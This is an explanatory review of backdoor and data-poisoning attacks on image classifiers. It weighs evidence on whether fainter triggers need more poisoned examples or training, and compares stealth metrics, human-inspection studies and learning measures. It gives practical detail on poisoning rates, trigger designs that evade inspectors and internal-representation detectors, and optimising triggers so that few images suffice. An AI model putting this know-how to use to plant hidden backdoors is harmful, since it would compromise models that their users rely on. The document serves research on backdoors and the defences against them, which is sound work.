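# The trade-off between trigger stealthiness and ease of learning in backdoor attacks

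## Backdoor triggers and the claimed trade-off

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model work normally on ordinary inputs but give an output the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually do this through data poisoning, which means adding a small number of altered examples to the model's training data. Most research on backdoor attacks concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into categories.

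*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack. In one demonstration, a classifier for American street signs mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on signs without a sticker fell by less than 1%, so a customer who tested the model on a private set of images would have had no reason to reject it.

A yellow square on a stop sign is easy to see, though, both on the road and in a training image that someone inspects. Attackers therefore have reason to prefer triggers that people can hardly notice, and researchers have built many of them since 2017. A recurring claim in this literature is that the fainter the trigger, the more poisoned examples or the longer the training a network needs before it responds reliably.

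### One small case

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds, frogs and automobiles. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, used it to reproduce the BadNets attack with a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in a corner of the image, covering nine of its 1,024 pixels.

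Suppose the target class is "bird". The attacker picks training images at random, puts the pattern in the corner of each and changes their labels to "bird". Someone then trains a network on the whole dataset as usual. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on the labels, and the data now include a frog, a horse and an automobile labeled "bird". These images have almost nothing in common except the pattern, so linking the pattern to "bird" is an easy way to reduce the error. The network then also classifies other photographs as birds when the attacker stamps the pattern on them. Turner and colleagues found the attack very effective with only about 75 poisoned images.

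Networks learn triggers easily because a trigger is a simple pattern that predicts the label, whereas objects such as birds vary in pose and colour. In *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common settings, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that networks tend to learn the simple mapping from trigger to target class before the harder mapping from objects to classes.

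The attack depends largely on the changed label. Turner and colleagues also tried adding the corner pattern only to correctly labelled images, which in the bird example means adding it to photographs of birds and keeping the label "bird". This attack mostly failed. Even with 25% of a class poisoned, only one of the ten possible target classes gave a success rate above 50%. A photograph of a bird already contains enough information to classify it as a bird, so the pattern adds little.

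A frog labeled "bird" looks wrong however faint the trigger is, so changing labels can expose an attack. Turner and colleagues avoid this with label-consistent poisoning, in which every altered image still has a label that looks right to a person. They make the birds slightly harder to classify by their own features, so that the trigger is again useful for classifying them. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), among others, calls attacks that change labels "dirty-label" and attacks that leave them unchanged "clean-label".

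### Poison rate, attack success rate and clean accuracy

The poison rate is the number of training examples that carry the trigger, divided by a total that differs between papers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Backdoor Learning*, divide by the whole training set. Turner and colleagues divide by the size of the target class. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, divide by the number of images outside the target class, which is 45,000 in the bird case. The table converts the five poisoning levels that Turner and colleagues used.

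| Poisoned images | Share of one class (5,000) | Share of the images outside the target class (45,000) | Share of the dataset (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.044% | 0.04% |
| 75 | 1.5% | 0.17% | 0.15% |
| 300 | 6% | 0.67% | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 25% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 11.1% | 10% |

In a dataset with ten equal classes, the same 300 poisoned images can be reported as a poison rate of 6% of one class or 0.6% of the whole training set, so a reader who confuses the two is off by a factor of ten. The conversion factor depends on the class when classes differ in size, as do the 43 classes in a common dataset of German traffic signs.

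A poisoning rate also doesn't show how many images were poisoned, because that depends on the size of the dataset. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face-recognition system whose dataset had around 600,000 images. They achieved a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned images, less than 0.01% of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the same rate would allow fewer than five poisoned images.

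The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. In the bird case there are 9,000 test photographs of things other than birds. The attacker stamps all of them, and if the network calls 8,100 of them birds, the attack success rate is 90%. Leaving out the real birds matters a little, because a network without any backdoor would call most of those birds too, with or without the pattern, and would score nearly 10% for doing its job. (Some definitions are looser on this point. The formula in a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, averages over the whole test set.)

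The trigger can be stronger at test time than in the training data. Chen and colleagues proposed using a faint pattern in the training images, which somebody might inspect, and a strong one when carrying out the attack. Turner and colleagues found that wherever a faint corner pattern gave a success rate above 20%, a fully visible pattern at test time raised the rate to essentially 100%. Success rates for the same invisible trigger can therefore differ greatly, so a comparison between triggers has to fix the trigger's strength at both training and test time.

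Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, here the 10,000 unaltered test photographs. As a rough baseline, Wu and colleagues report 93.65% for a common network trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. A successful backdoor barely changes clean accuracy. Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attacks had no apparent effect on it (92% with randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images in training, 87% without), except when all 5,000 images of the target class carried the trigger. In that case, the network relied completely on the trigger and misclassified every image of that class that lacked it.

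### Kinds of trigger

Four families of trigger account for most of the evidence on the trade-off.

A patch trigger, such as the corner pattern, replaces a small region of the image and is easy to see at full contrast.

A blended trigger covers the whole image at low opacity, like a watermark. Chen and colleagues, who introduced it, compute each pixel as a weighted average, α·k + (1 − α)·x, where α is the opacity, k is the pattern and x is the original image. As α rises from 0 to 1, the result changes from the original image to the pattern alone.

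A warping trigger shifts an image's existing pixels slightly, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched, and adds nothing new. The standard example is WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), which applies the same smooth distortion to every poisoned image.

A sample-specific trigger differs from image to image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes one such attack, known as SSBA or ISSBA, in which a neural network hides the same short string in each poisoned image as faint noise. The noise depends on the image, so no single pattern of pixels recurs across the poisoned images.

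These families overlap. Wu and colleagues also class WaNet as sample-specific, which is reasonable because the same distortion changes the pixels of a frog and an automobile differently. Some triggers are plainly visible but need not seem odd. Abbasi and colleagues list "semantic" triggers, which are ordinary things such as a pair of glasses.

### What the attacker controls

Wu and colleagues divide attackers into those who can only manipulate the training data and those who also control the training process. The first kind might be an insider on a data-collection team or someone who posts a poisoned dataset online. Chen and colleagues assume an especially weak attacker of this kind, who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data. SSBA also needs only poisoned data.

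The second kind of attacker trains the model and hands it over. In the original setting, described by Gu and colleagues, a customer outsources the training, and the trainer may change the learning settings or even write the weights by hand. The corner patch itself does not require this much control, and Wu and colleagues classify it as data poisoning. Nguyen and Tran give the attacker total control over training. They found that, without further measures, networks tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warp instead of the warp itself. They used this control to add a "noise mode", in which some training images receive a randomly altered warp and keep their correct labels. These cover samples teach the network to respond to one particular warp and ignore others.

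An attacker who only supplies data has reason to poison few examples, because each one raises the risk of detection. The number hardly matters if the attacker runs the training, since the customer may never see the data. WaNet's published setting, with 10% of training images poisoned and another 20% in noise mode, was chosen when there was little reason to limit poisoned examples, so it is weak evidence about how many a warp needs.

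The same caution applies to many published poisoning rates. Li and colleagues tested both SSBA and the visible patch at 10%, so that rate can't be used to compare the two triggers. Even explicit "minimum" rates can mislead. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) lists 7% as the minimum for a BadNets patch to exceed a 90% success rate, but Turner and colleagues' reproduction was already very effective at 0.15%. A gap that large probably reflects different experimental set-ups more than any property of patches. Measuring how stealthiness affects ease of learning requires experiments that vary the trigger and the poisoning rate while holding everything else fixed.

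### The claim

The claimed trade-off is that, other things equal, a trigger that is harder for people to perceive needs more poisoned examples or more training before a network responds to it reliably.

"Stealth" here means perceptual stealth, or how hard it is for a person to notice the trigger in an image. Other papers use the word differently. In their survey, Li and colleagues also treat a low poison rate as a form of stealth, which makes the trade-off one between two kinds of stealth. Xu and colleagues describe a "stealth-potency trade-off" for an attack that changes only the training labels, not the images, and by stealth they mean that clean accuracy does not drop.

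In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) formalize this idea. They describe what an attack requires with two numbers, the poison rate π and the trigger strength α, which is the size of the change the trigger makes to an input. Here π is the poisoned share of the class from which the attacker takes images. Their model has two equal classes, so the poisoned share of the whole dataset is π/2. The budget curve α(π; a) is the smallest trigger strength that achieves a chosen attack success rate a at poison rate π. If the curve rises as π shrinks, an attacker with fewer poisoned examples needs a stronger trigger.

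Turner and colleagues lowered the contrast of the corner pattern in a label-consistent attack on one CIFAR-10 class. The fainter patterns no longer worked with 75 poisoned images but still worked with 300.

Several recent papers report the same tendency in passing:

- Experiments in *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector for poisoned images, held the poison rate fixed and shrank the triggers. Every attack struggled to keep a high success rate.
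- *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) discusses a trigger that coarsens an image's colours, and notes that a coarsening slight enough to stay hidden is difficult to learn.
- *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) concerns programs that learn to act by imitating recorded demonstrations. At a fixed poison rate, a patch of subtle noise did worse than a red square. But the red square stopped improving at about 5×5 pixels, so past some point extra visibility bought the attacker nothing.

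None of this settles the general claim, because trigger strength and perceptibility are different quantities. They presumably rise together within one family of triggers, since a blended pattern at higher opacity is both a larger change and easier to see, but they may not across families. Nguyen and Tran based WaNet on the observation that people are bad at recognising subtle warping while machines are excellent at it. If they are right, a warp could be nearly invisible to a reviewer and still be easy for a network to learn. An attacker would still need more examples if they made a given warp weaker, but choosing a warp over a patch might make the trigger harder to see without requiring more examples.

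The phrase "other things equal" also allows for attackers who make a subtle trigger easier to learn by other means. Feng and colleagues report a visually subtle trigger that keeps a success rate of at least 90% at a poison rate of 0.01% or less, which is at most five images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. They optimise the trigger in advance using a stand-in model, so that triggered images fall near the boundaries between classes, where changing a few labels can greatly shift the network's decisions. Their result leaves open whether faintness makes an unoptimised trigger, such as an ordinary faint overlay, harder to learn, but it suggests that computation can replace some of the poisoned examples.

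## What makes a trigger stealthy, and how stealth is measured

Papers on backdoor attacks call an attack stealthy for any of four reasons: the trigger is hard for people to see, the altered images have labels that look right, the attacker poisoned only a few images, or the poisoned images don't stand out inside the trained network, so a program examining the network can't pick them out as a group. An attack can have one of these properties without the others.

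### Four properties under one name

Li and colleagues point out that invisible attacks usually still change labels, and a faint trigger doesn't hide a wrong label. Label-consistent poisoning avoids wrong labels, but when it uses a full-contrast corner pattern, the trigger is easy to see.

Poisoning very few images also makes an attack harder to detect. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WPDA*, hid a trigger in selected frequency bands of an image and reached a 98.12% success rate on CIFAR-10 with two poisoned images out of 50,000. The other attacks they tried all stayed below 13% with so few. Both poisoned images have changed labels, which an inspector might well notice, but few inspectors would ever see either image. In contrast, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, attacked datasets enlarged with computer-generated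 images, using a practically invisible trigger and correct labels, but they put the trigger in 20% of the target class.

The fourth property concerns the network's internal representation, the long list of numbers it computes from an image before choosing a class. If the triggered images have similar representations, they form a cluster that a program can find even when nobody can see the trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) gives examples of attacks that are stealthy to the eye or in their representations, but not both. WaNet's warp is hard to see but produces representations that a defender can separate from those of clean images. Another attack, Adap-Patch, uses visible patches but avoids a separate cluster by leaving some triggered images with their correct labels, which weakens the link between trigger and target class.

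*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measures this for ten attacks. One of its measures, the silhouette score, is near 0 when clean and poisoned images overlap inside the network and near 1 when they form two distant groups. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the score was 0.05 for Adap-Patch and 0.36 for a BadNets patch, and both backdoors worked (92.2% and 100% success). But a low score can also mean that the attack failed. With 5% of the dataset poisoned, Adap-Patch scored 0.25 and succeeded only 30% of the time.

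Tajalli and colleagues found no general trade-off between hiding a trigger from people and hiding it from programs. Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poison rate, the size of the change to the image was almost unrelated to how separable the representations were (an average rank correlation of −0.09 within each dataset). However, Xu and Koffas report that invisible triggers can stand out even more inside the network than visible ones. They suggest that a small change to the pixels needs a stronger internal response to change the output.

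Different tests of the same trigger can also conflict. Nguyen and Tran applied an outlier test, based on the direction in which the representations vary most, to 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, and the two groups overlapped completely. Yet Tajalli and colleagues warped 5% of CIFAR-10 and measured a silhouette score of 0.38, about as high as for the patch above. Whether a poisoned image is an outlier depends on the test and on how the attacker trained the model.

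### Measuring the change to an image

Perceptual stealth depends on whether people notice the trigger, but testing this with people is slow, so most papers compute a score from the images instead. Li and colleagues define an attack's "perceivable risk" as the share of poisoned images that a person or machine can detect. They show that a common kind of invisible attack amounts to replacing the person or machine with a limit on the pixel distance between the poisoned and original images.

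Pixel distances add up the changes to individual pixel values. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels, and a higher number means a closer match. For images with values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

Neither number depends on where in the image the changes fall. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Suppose one trigger changes all three colours in a 3×3 patch by 128 levels, about half the full range. It changes 27 values, and the total squared change is 27 × 128² = 442,368. A second trigger that changes every value in the image by 12 levels has the same total, 3,072 × 12² = 442,368.

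| Measure | 3×3 patch, changed by 128 | Whole image, changed by 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 144 | 144 |
| PSNR | 26.5 dB | 26.5 dB |
| Sum of absolute changes | 3,456 | 36,864 |
| Largest single change | 128 | 12 |

The patch is a distinct square that a viewer can point to. If the thin change shifts every pixel in the same direction, the picture becomes slightly lighter or darker, and most people would probably not notice. If it raises some pixels and lowers others at random, it produces a fine grain that is visible against a clear sky but not in foliage. All three pictures have the same PSNR. The patch and the thin change do differ in the last two rows of the table, but the patch is smaller in one row and larger in the other.

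Real triggers can also have nearly identical scores. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of 26.53 for a BadNets patch and 26.58 for WaNet's warp. A warp can score this badly because shifting an edge by a fraction of a pixel considerably changes the pixel values along it, even though the edge looks much the same.

Two other common measures are designed to match human vision more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images for brightness, contrast and pattern, then averages the results, so identical images score 1. A small patch lowers the scores of only a few windows, however obvious it is, while a warp slightly lowers nearly all of them. On the same Tiny ImageNet images, SSIM was 0.96 for the patch and 0.93 for the warp, so by this measure the patch would be the stealthier trigger.

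LPIPS feeds both images to a pretrained network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ, with 0 for identical images. The patch and the warp scored almost the same, at 0.042 and 0.040. LPIPS is less suited to measuring stealth because it relies on a network and so may register changes that no person would see, while the triggers of interest are those that networks detect and people overlook.

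The ranking can also differ between papers. On CIFAR-10, *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (Chen, 2024) reports a higher SSIM for the patch than for the warp (0.983 against 0.975) but a higher PSNR for the warp (29.6 against 25.4). In Tajalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the warp scored higher on both measures. Details such as the size and colour of the patch may explain the difference.

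Measured stealth also depends on whether researchers use the training images, which an inspector might see, or the test images. For Adap-Patch, Tajalli and colleagues found a PSNR of 28.7 for the training images and 18.2 for the test images, which carry a stronger trigger.

All the measures so far need the original image. Wu and colleagues, in BackdoorBench, add several that don't:

- The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images by the statistics of their representations in a standard network. Wu and colleagues compare poisoned images with clean images of the target class. If the attacker has labelled frogs as birds, the distance must partly reflect the difference between frogs and birds, whatever the trigger looks like. FID also can't assess a single image.
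- BRISQUE grades one image by how far its local brightness statistics depart from those of natural photographs. It responds to blur and noise. A sharp photograph of a frog in the "bird" class would presumably score well.
- CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with text. Wu and colleagues use it to grade images for quality, noisiness, naturalness and reality. These are impressions of the whole picture, so a small mark in a corner may hardly affect them.

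By these measures and SSIM, Wu and colleagues found little difference between poisoned and clean images for most attacks, and concluded that most are stealthy. They discuss two exceptions. The first, Input-Aware, is a sample-specific attack that uses a network to generate its triggers. Its design doesn't limit how noticeable a trigger can be, and Wu and colleagues describe the result as "often highly visible". Varying the trigger between images therefore doesn't make it hard to see, although SSBA's triggers are both sample-specific and inconspicuous. The second, LF, restricts its trigger to smooth, low-frequency changes but doesn't limit their size, which may explain its poor FID.

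All of these scores depend on the image as well as the trigger. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* shows the same blended cartoon pattern on different photographs. The pattern is easy to see on an all-white area and much harder to see on a busy background. An attacker can therefore gain some stealth by choosing which images to poison, without changing the trigger. The eye is also more sensitive to changes in green than in blue, but mean squared error counts both equally.

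### What people notice

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot images altered by five triggers. For each trigger, they mixed 25 photographs of German traffic signs with an altered copy of each. Forty people judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per trigger. The participants had learned beforehand how the attack worked and what to look for.

| Trigger | Altered images judged genuine | Genuine images judged altered |
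|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Artificial reflection (ReFool) | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 38.6% | 17.4% |

The warp was much harder to spot than the other triggers, but people could still detect it. They recognised 61% of the warped images and wrongly flagged only 17% of the genuine ones, whereas guessing would give 50% for both. Nguyen and Tran attribute some of the correct detections to small distortions, such as a round sign that was not quite round or a straight edge with a slight curve. Traffic signs have exact shapes, so the same warp may well be harder to notice in a picture of a frog.

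Only 1.4% of images altered with the blended pattern passed as genuine, a smaller share than with the patch. Wu and colleagues nevertheless class blended triggers as "invisible" in their benchmark, while Xu and Koffas say inspectors detect them easily. A blended trigger's visibility depends heavily on its opacity, and classifying it as "invisible" doesn't replace testing it with people.

Xiang and colleagues have stronger evidence of invisibility for their own trigger, which alters a picture at an intermediate stage of its generation by an image model. They asked 20 people to pick out the one altered image in each group of five, using 200 groups for each of three datasets. The participants again knew the typical signs of a trigger, but they chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, close to the 80% expected from guessing. However, Xiang and colleagues note that flaws in generated pictures make triggers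 harder to identify. The result may therefore not carry over to ordinary photographs.

*Megatron* (2024) presents a label-consistent attack on vision transformers and tests its stealth on volunteers. They viewed each original image side by side with its altered copy and rated the similarity from 1 to 5. More than half of the altered images scored above 4.9. The volunteers then saw the pairs in shuffled order and had to pick the altered image. For about half of the images, fewer than 48% of the answers were correct, which is no better than guessing. This result doesn't show how easy the other half were to identify.

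An inspector of training data has no original to compare an image with, so they look for anything odd. A photograph with a slight blue tint may differ plainly from its original and still look normal by itself. A semantic trigger such as a pair of glasses is a large change but doesn't look suspicious. An inspector is very unlikely to find a trigger that people miss even with the original beside it, but may also miss one that people notice in that comparison. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS have the same limitation as side-by-side tests, because they also measure difference from the original. It is uncertain how much having the original helps people find a trigger, because none of these studies tested the same trigger both with and without it. Nguyen and Tran's test falls somewhere between the two conditions, because the originals were mixed in with the triggered copies but not shown next to them.

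Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) came closest to reproducing the inspector's real task in *META-SIFT*. They recruited 48 professional labellers from three companies and prepared 16 versions of a 1,000-image sample of CIFAR-10, each with 100 images poisoned by a different attack. Three labellers checked each version, viewing one image at a time with its label and deciding whether the image was clean and matched the label.

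Detection depended almost entirely on whether the attack changed the label. The labellers missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average when an attack changed both image and label, 8.3% when it changed only the label, and over 86% when it changed only the image. Adding a trigger to a mislabelled image thus did not help the labellers detect it, and they presumably caught most of these images by the label alone. On image-only attacks they did little better than chance, since they also wrongly flagged 9.1% of the clean images, and someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would miss 90%. The photographs were tiny and blurry, and Zeng and colleagues say that the effect of resolution still needs study.

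### A visible patch in 75 images or a warp in 2,500

Turner and colleagues' corner patch was very effective with about 75 poisoned images when they changed the labels. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a warp reached a 98.5% success rate with 2,500 poisoned images (5% of the dataset) and 95.3% with 1,000. Which attack is stealthier depends on which property of stealth is compared.

The warp is harder to see in any one image, but both attacks change labels. If the attacker picks images at random, about one in ten already belongs to the target class, so the patch attack creates about 68 wrong labels and the warp attack about 2,250. Zeng and colleagues' labellers readily caught wrong labels, so the warp's subtlety would do little to hide the attack from someone who checks the labels.

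Even if inspectors ignored the labels, they would probably find more warped images than patched ones. There are 33 times as many warped images, so a complete inspection would turn up fewer of them only if a patch were more than 33 times as likely to be recognised as a warp. In Nguyen and Tran's study, people recognised 91.3% of the patches and 61.4% of the warps, which makes a patch only about 1.5 times as likely to be recognised. Warps may be harder to recognise in CIFAR-10 than on traffic signs, but the difference would have to be very large to change the result.

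The patch attack is easier to recognise as an attack once an inspector has found two examples, because two frog images with the same square in the same corner are hard to explain except as tampering. The warp attack would give the inspector many more images to question, but mislabelled frogs with no visible mark look like the ordinary labelling mistakes that large datasets contain.

Neither the warp nor the patch is clearly stealthier inside the network. Tajalli and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.38 for the warp in 2,500 images and 0.36 for a patch in 150, the smallest number of patched images they tested. The patch stood out more on their other measure of separation, the distance between the two distributions of representations (2.54 against 1.83 for the warp).

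## What makes a trigger easy to learn, and how learning is measured

According to the claimed trade-off, an attacker who uses a faint trigger needs more poisoned examples or more training. Researchers count the poisoned examples, and they measure the training needed mostly by following the network's errors on those examples while it trains. A trigger can require few poisoned examples but a lot of training, or the reverse.

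### Counting poisoned examples

The most direct measure of how easily a trigger is learned is the smallest number of poisoned examples needed to reach a chosen attack success rate. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) shows how the success rate rises with the number of poisoned examples when the trigger is a pattern of faint vertical stripes. Hayase and Oh added the stripes to CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks, relabelled them "deer", and trained a network to tell trucks from deer.

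| Poisoned images | Success rate, ordinary poisoned images | Success rate, specially designed poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 72.1% |
| 30 | 49.6% | 90.7% |
| 100 | 79.1% | |
| 300 | 89.3% | |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | |

The number of poisoned images needed depends heavily on the target success rate. About 30 ordinary poisoned images were enough to mislead the network half the time, but reaching 95% took more than three times as many images as reaching 89%. The same trigger will therefore look much harder to learn in a paper that uses a 95% target than in one that uses 80%.

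The number of poisoned images needed also depends on the images that carry the trigger. For the last column, Hayase and Oh used a mathematical approximation of training to adjust the poisoned images to maximize their effect. With the same stripes on the test images, 30 of these adjusted images did slightly better than 300 ordinary poisoned ones.

How easily a network learns a trigger can also depend on the rest of the dataset. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, altered a single corner pixel in 4% of the images in a dataset of German traffic signs, and the attack succeeded only 1% of the time. When they added five other attacks to the same dataset, the single-pixel attack succeeded 93% of the time. They suspect that one of the other triggers, a patch in the same corner, had led the network to use that part of the image.

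### The budget curve

The budget curve of Seddik and Seddik, the weakest trigger that suffices at each poison rate, connects the number of examples to the strength of the trigger. In symbols,

α(π; a) = min { α : ASR(π, α) ≥ a },

where ASR(π, α) is the attack success rate at poison rate π and trigger strength α, and a is the rate the attacker wants.

Suppose someone trains nine networks with a blended trigger, one for each combination of three opacities and three numbers of poisoned images, and gets the following success rates (the figures are invented).

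| Opacity | 50 images | 150 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 38% | 91% |
| 10% | 41% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

The budget curve for a = 90% shows the lowest opacity in each column that gives a success rate of at least 90%. The attacker needs an opacity of 20% with 50 poisoned images, 10% with 150 and 5% with 500. Similarly, the first success rate of at least 90% in a row gives the number of images needed at that opacity, such as 150 at 10%. If all three columns had first reached 90% at the same opacity, the curve would be flat, and the attacker could poison fewer images without making the trigger more visible.

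Seddik and Seddik measure how strong a trigger must be at each poison rate to reach success rates of 60% and 90%. They vary the poison rate from 1% to 36% of the class that supplies the poisoned examples, and use binary search to find the required strength at each rate. They then fit a single number that describes how steeply the required strength rises as the poison rate falls.

A budget curve compares strengths within one family of triggers. Strength means opacity for an overlay but displacement for a warp, so their curves have different units, and comparing them requires converting both strengths to a common measure of visibility. Each curve is also measured under a fixed training procedure, so it doesn't show whether a weaker trigger would have worked with longer training.

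### How fast the loss falls

Measures of learning speed are based on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For most image classifiers, the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the example's label. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes gives the label a probability of 10%, so the loss is 2.3. At a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1. Researchers average the loss over all poisoned images after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and compare it with the average for clean images.

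*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compares the training loss on poisoned and clean images for nine attacks that each poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs. The loss on poisoned images fell even faster at higher poison rates.

Wu and colleagues also varied trigger strength, training PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. With a blended trigger at an opacity of 0.2, the loss on poisoned images fell faster as the poison rate rose. With the poison rate fixed at 10%, the loss fell faster when they raised the blended trigger's opacity or strengthened the stripes of the SIG attack. Stronger triggers therefore took less training to learn, as expected from the claimed trade-off.

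The SIG result is the weaker of the two. SIG leaves labels correct, so it can only poison images of the target class, which make up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10. If the 10% poisoning rate is a share of the whole dataset, every image of the target class carried stripes and no other image did, which is an unusually easy pattern to learn.

More generally, the loss is an unreliable measure of whether a network has learned the trigger when an attack keeps labels correct. A network can classify a correctly labelled bird without using the corner pattern of Turner and colleagues, so the loss on that image can fall as quickly as on any other bird image while the network learns nothing about the trigger. A falling loss is better evidence when the labels are wrong, because the object in the picture then suggests a different class from the label.

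### Forgetting

A network may classify an image correctly in one epoch and get it wrong in the next. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) counted how often this happened to poisoned images. They recorded a forgetting event whenever the network assigned a poisoned image to the target class at one step of training and to another class at the next. In one test on CIFAR-10, the trigger was an overlay at 15% opacity, and there was one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones. Of the poisoned images, 66.1% had no forgetting events, 17.0% had one and 16.9% had at least two.

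Wu and colleagues calculated forgetting ratios for poisoned and clean images under a blended attack. The network forgot poisoned images less often as the poison rate and the opacity rose, and when both were high enough, it forgot them less often than clean ones. This agrees with their results on the loss. However, a network can only forget what it has learned, so a low forgetting ratio indicates easy learning only if the loss is also low.

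The poisoned images that a network retains most easily contribute least to the backdoor. Xia and colleagues removed poisoned images in order, starting with those that the network had never forgotten. Removing the first 40% barely changed the attack's success rate. The rate dropped quickly once they had removed more than about 60% and began removing images that the network had forgotten. They also found that a higher poison rate mostly added images that the network never forgot, while the number that it forgot more than once stayed about the same. This may partly explain why each extra poisoned image helps the attacker less than the one before.

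Xia and colleagues then searched for forgettable images and poisoned those, using the same overlay trigger throughout. The selected images were harder to learn, as measured by forgetting, but on CIFAR-10 the attack needed only 47% to 75% as many of them as it did with random selection.

### Why more examples speed up learning

Wu and colleagues use gradients to explain the effect of the poison rate. An example's gradient shows how to change each of the network's weights to reduce the loss on that example. A training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and uses the result to adjust the weights. Gradients that point in similar directions therefore produce a larger combined change than conflicting gradients, which partly cancel.

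Wu and colleagues use the gradient signal-to-noise ratio to measure how closely the gradients from different images agree. They divide the squared mean of each weight's gradients by their variance, then average the result over all weights. Under the blended attack, the ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones at every poison rate and opacity tested, especially early in training. They attribute this to the labels, because all poisoned images push the network towards the same class, while clean images push it towards ten different ones. The gradients of poisoned images were also much larger, which they attribute to images of very different objects being forced into one class.

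At a poison rate of 0.1%, however, these strong and consistent gradients have little effect because they are too few to dominate an update. In CIFAR-10, 0.1% of the training images is 50 images. With the batch size of 128 that Alex and colleagues use, only about one batch in eight contains a poisoned image, and clean images alone determine the other updates. At 10%, an average batch contains about 13 poisoned images.

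This explains the effect of the poison rate better than the effect of opacity. Some of the agreement is probably unrelated to the trigger, since a group of clean bird photographs would also push the network towards a single class. Comparing with one clean class, instead of all ten together, would show how much the trigger adds. Wrong labels would also produce large gradients without any trigger, at least after the network has started to recognise objects.

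A linear classifier shows why a trigger's opacity could affect how easily it is learned. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the gradient for a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel. Halving a pattern's opacity therefore halves its contribution to the part of the gradient that all poisoned images share. Deep networks are more complicated, but a fainter pattern presumably gives them a weaker shared signal too.

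### A patch that is slow to learn but works

The small BadNets patch is an exception. In some of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the loss on patched images fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, yet the trained network had a high attack success rate.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the patch is too small to survive data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images to add variety. Turner and colleagues also warn that augmentation can hide a corner pattern during training, so they repeat the pattern in all four corners to keep it visible.

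Some arithmetic makes the suspicion plausible. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border to each image and then cuts out a random 32×32 window. If a 3×3 pattern sits in the corner of the original image, the window contains all of it 31% of the time and none of it 40% of the time. An overlay that covers the whole image loses at most a strip along the edges.

When the crop misses the patch, the training image is an ordinary frog labelled "bird", and the network can reduce the loss on it only by memorising it. The average loss on poisoned images would stay high even if the network had fully learned to respond to the patch. Test images keep the whole patch, so the success rate could still be high. If so, the loss falls slowly because of the cropping, and this doesn't mean that the patch is hard to learn. Training the same network without augmentation would test this explanation.

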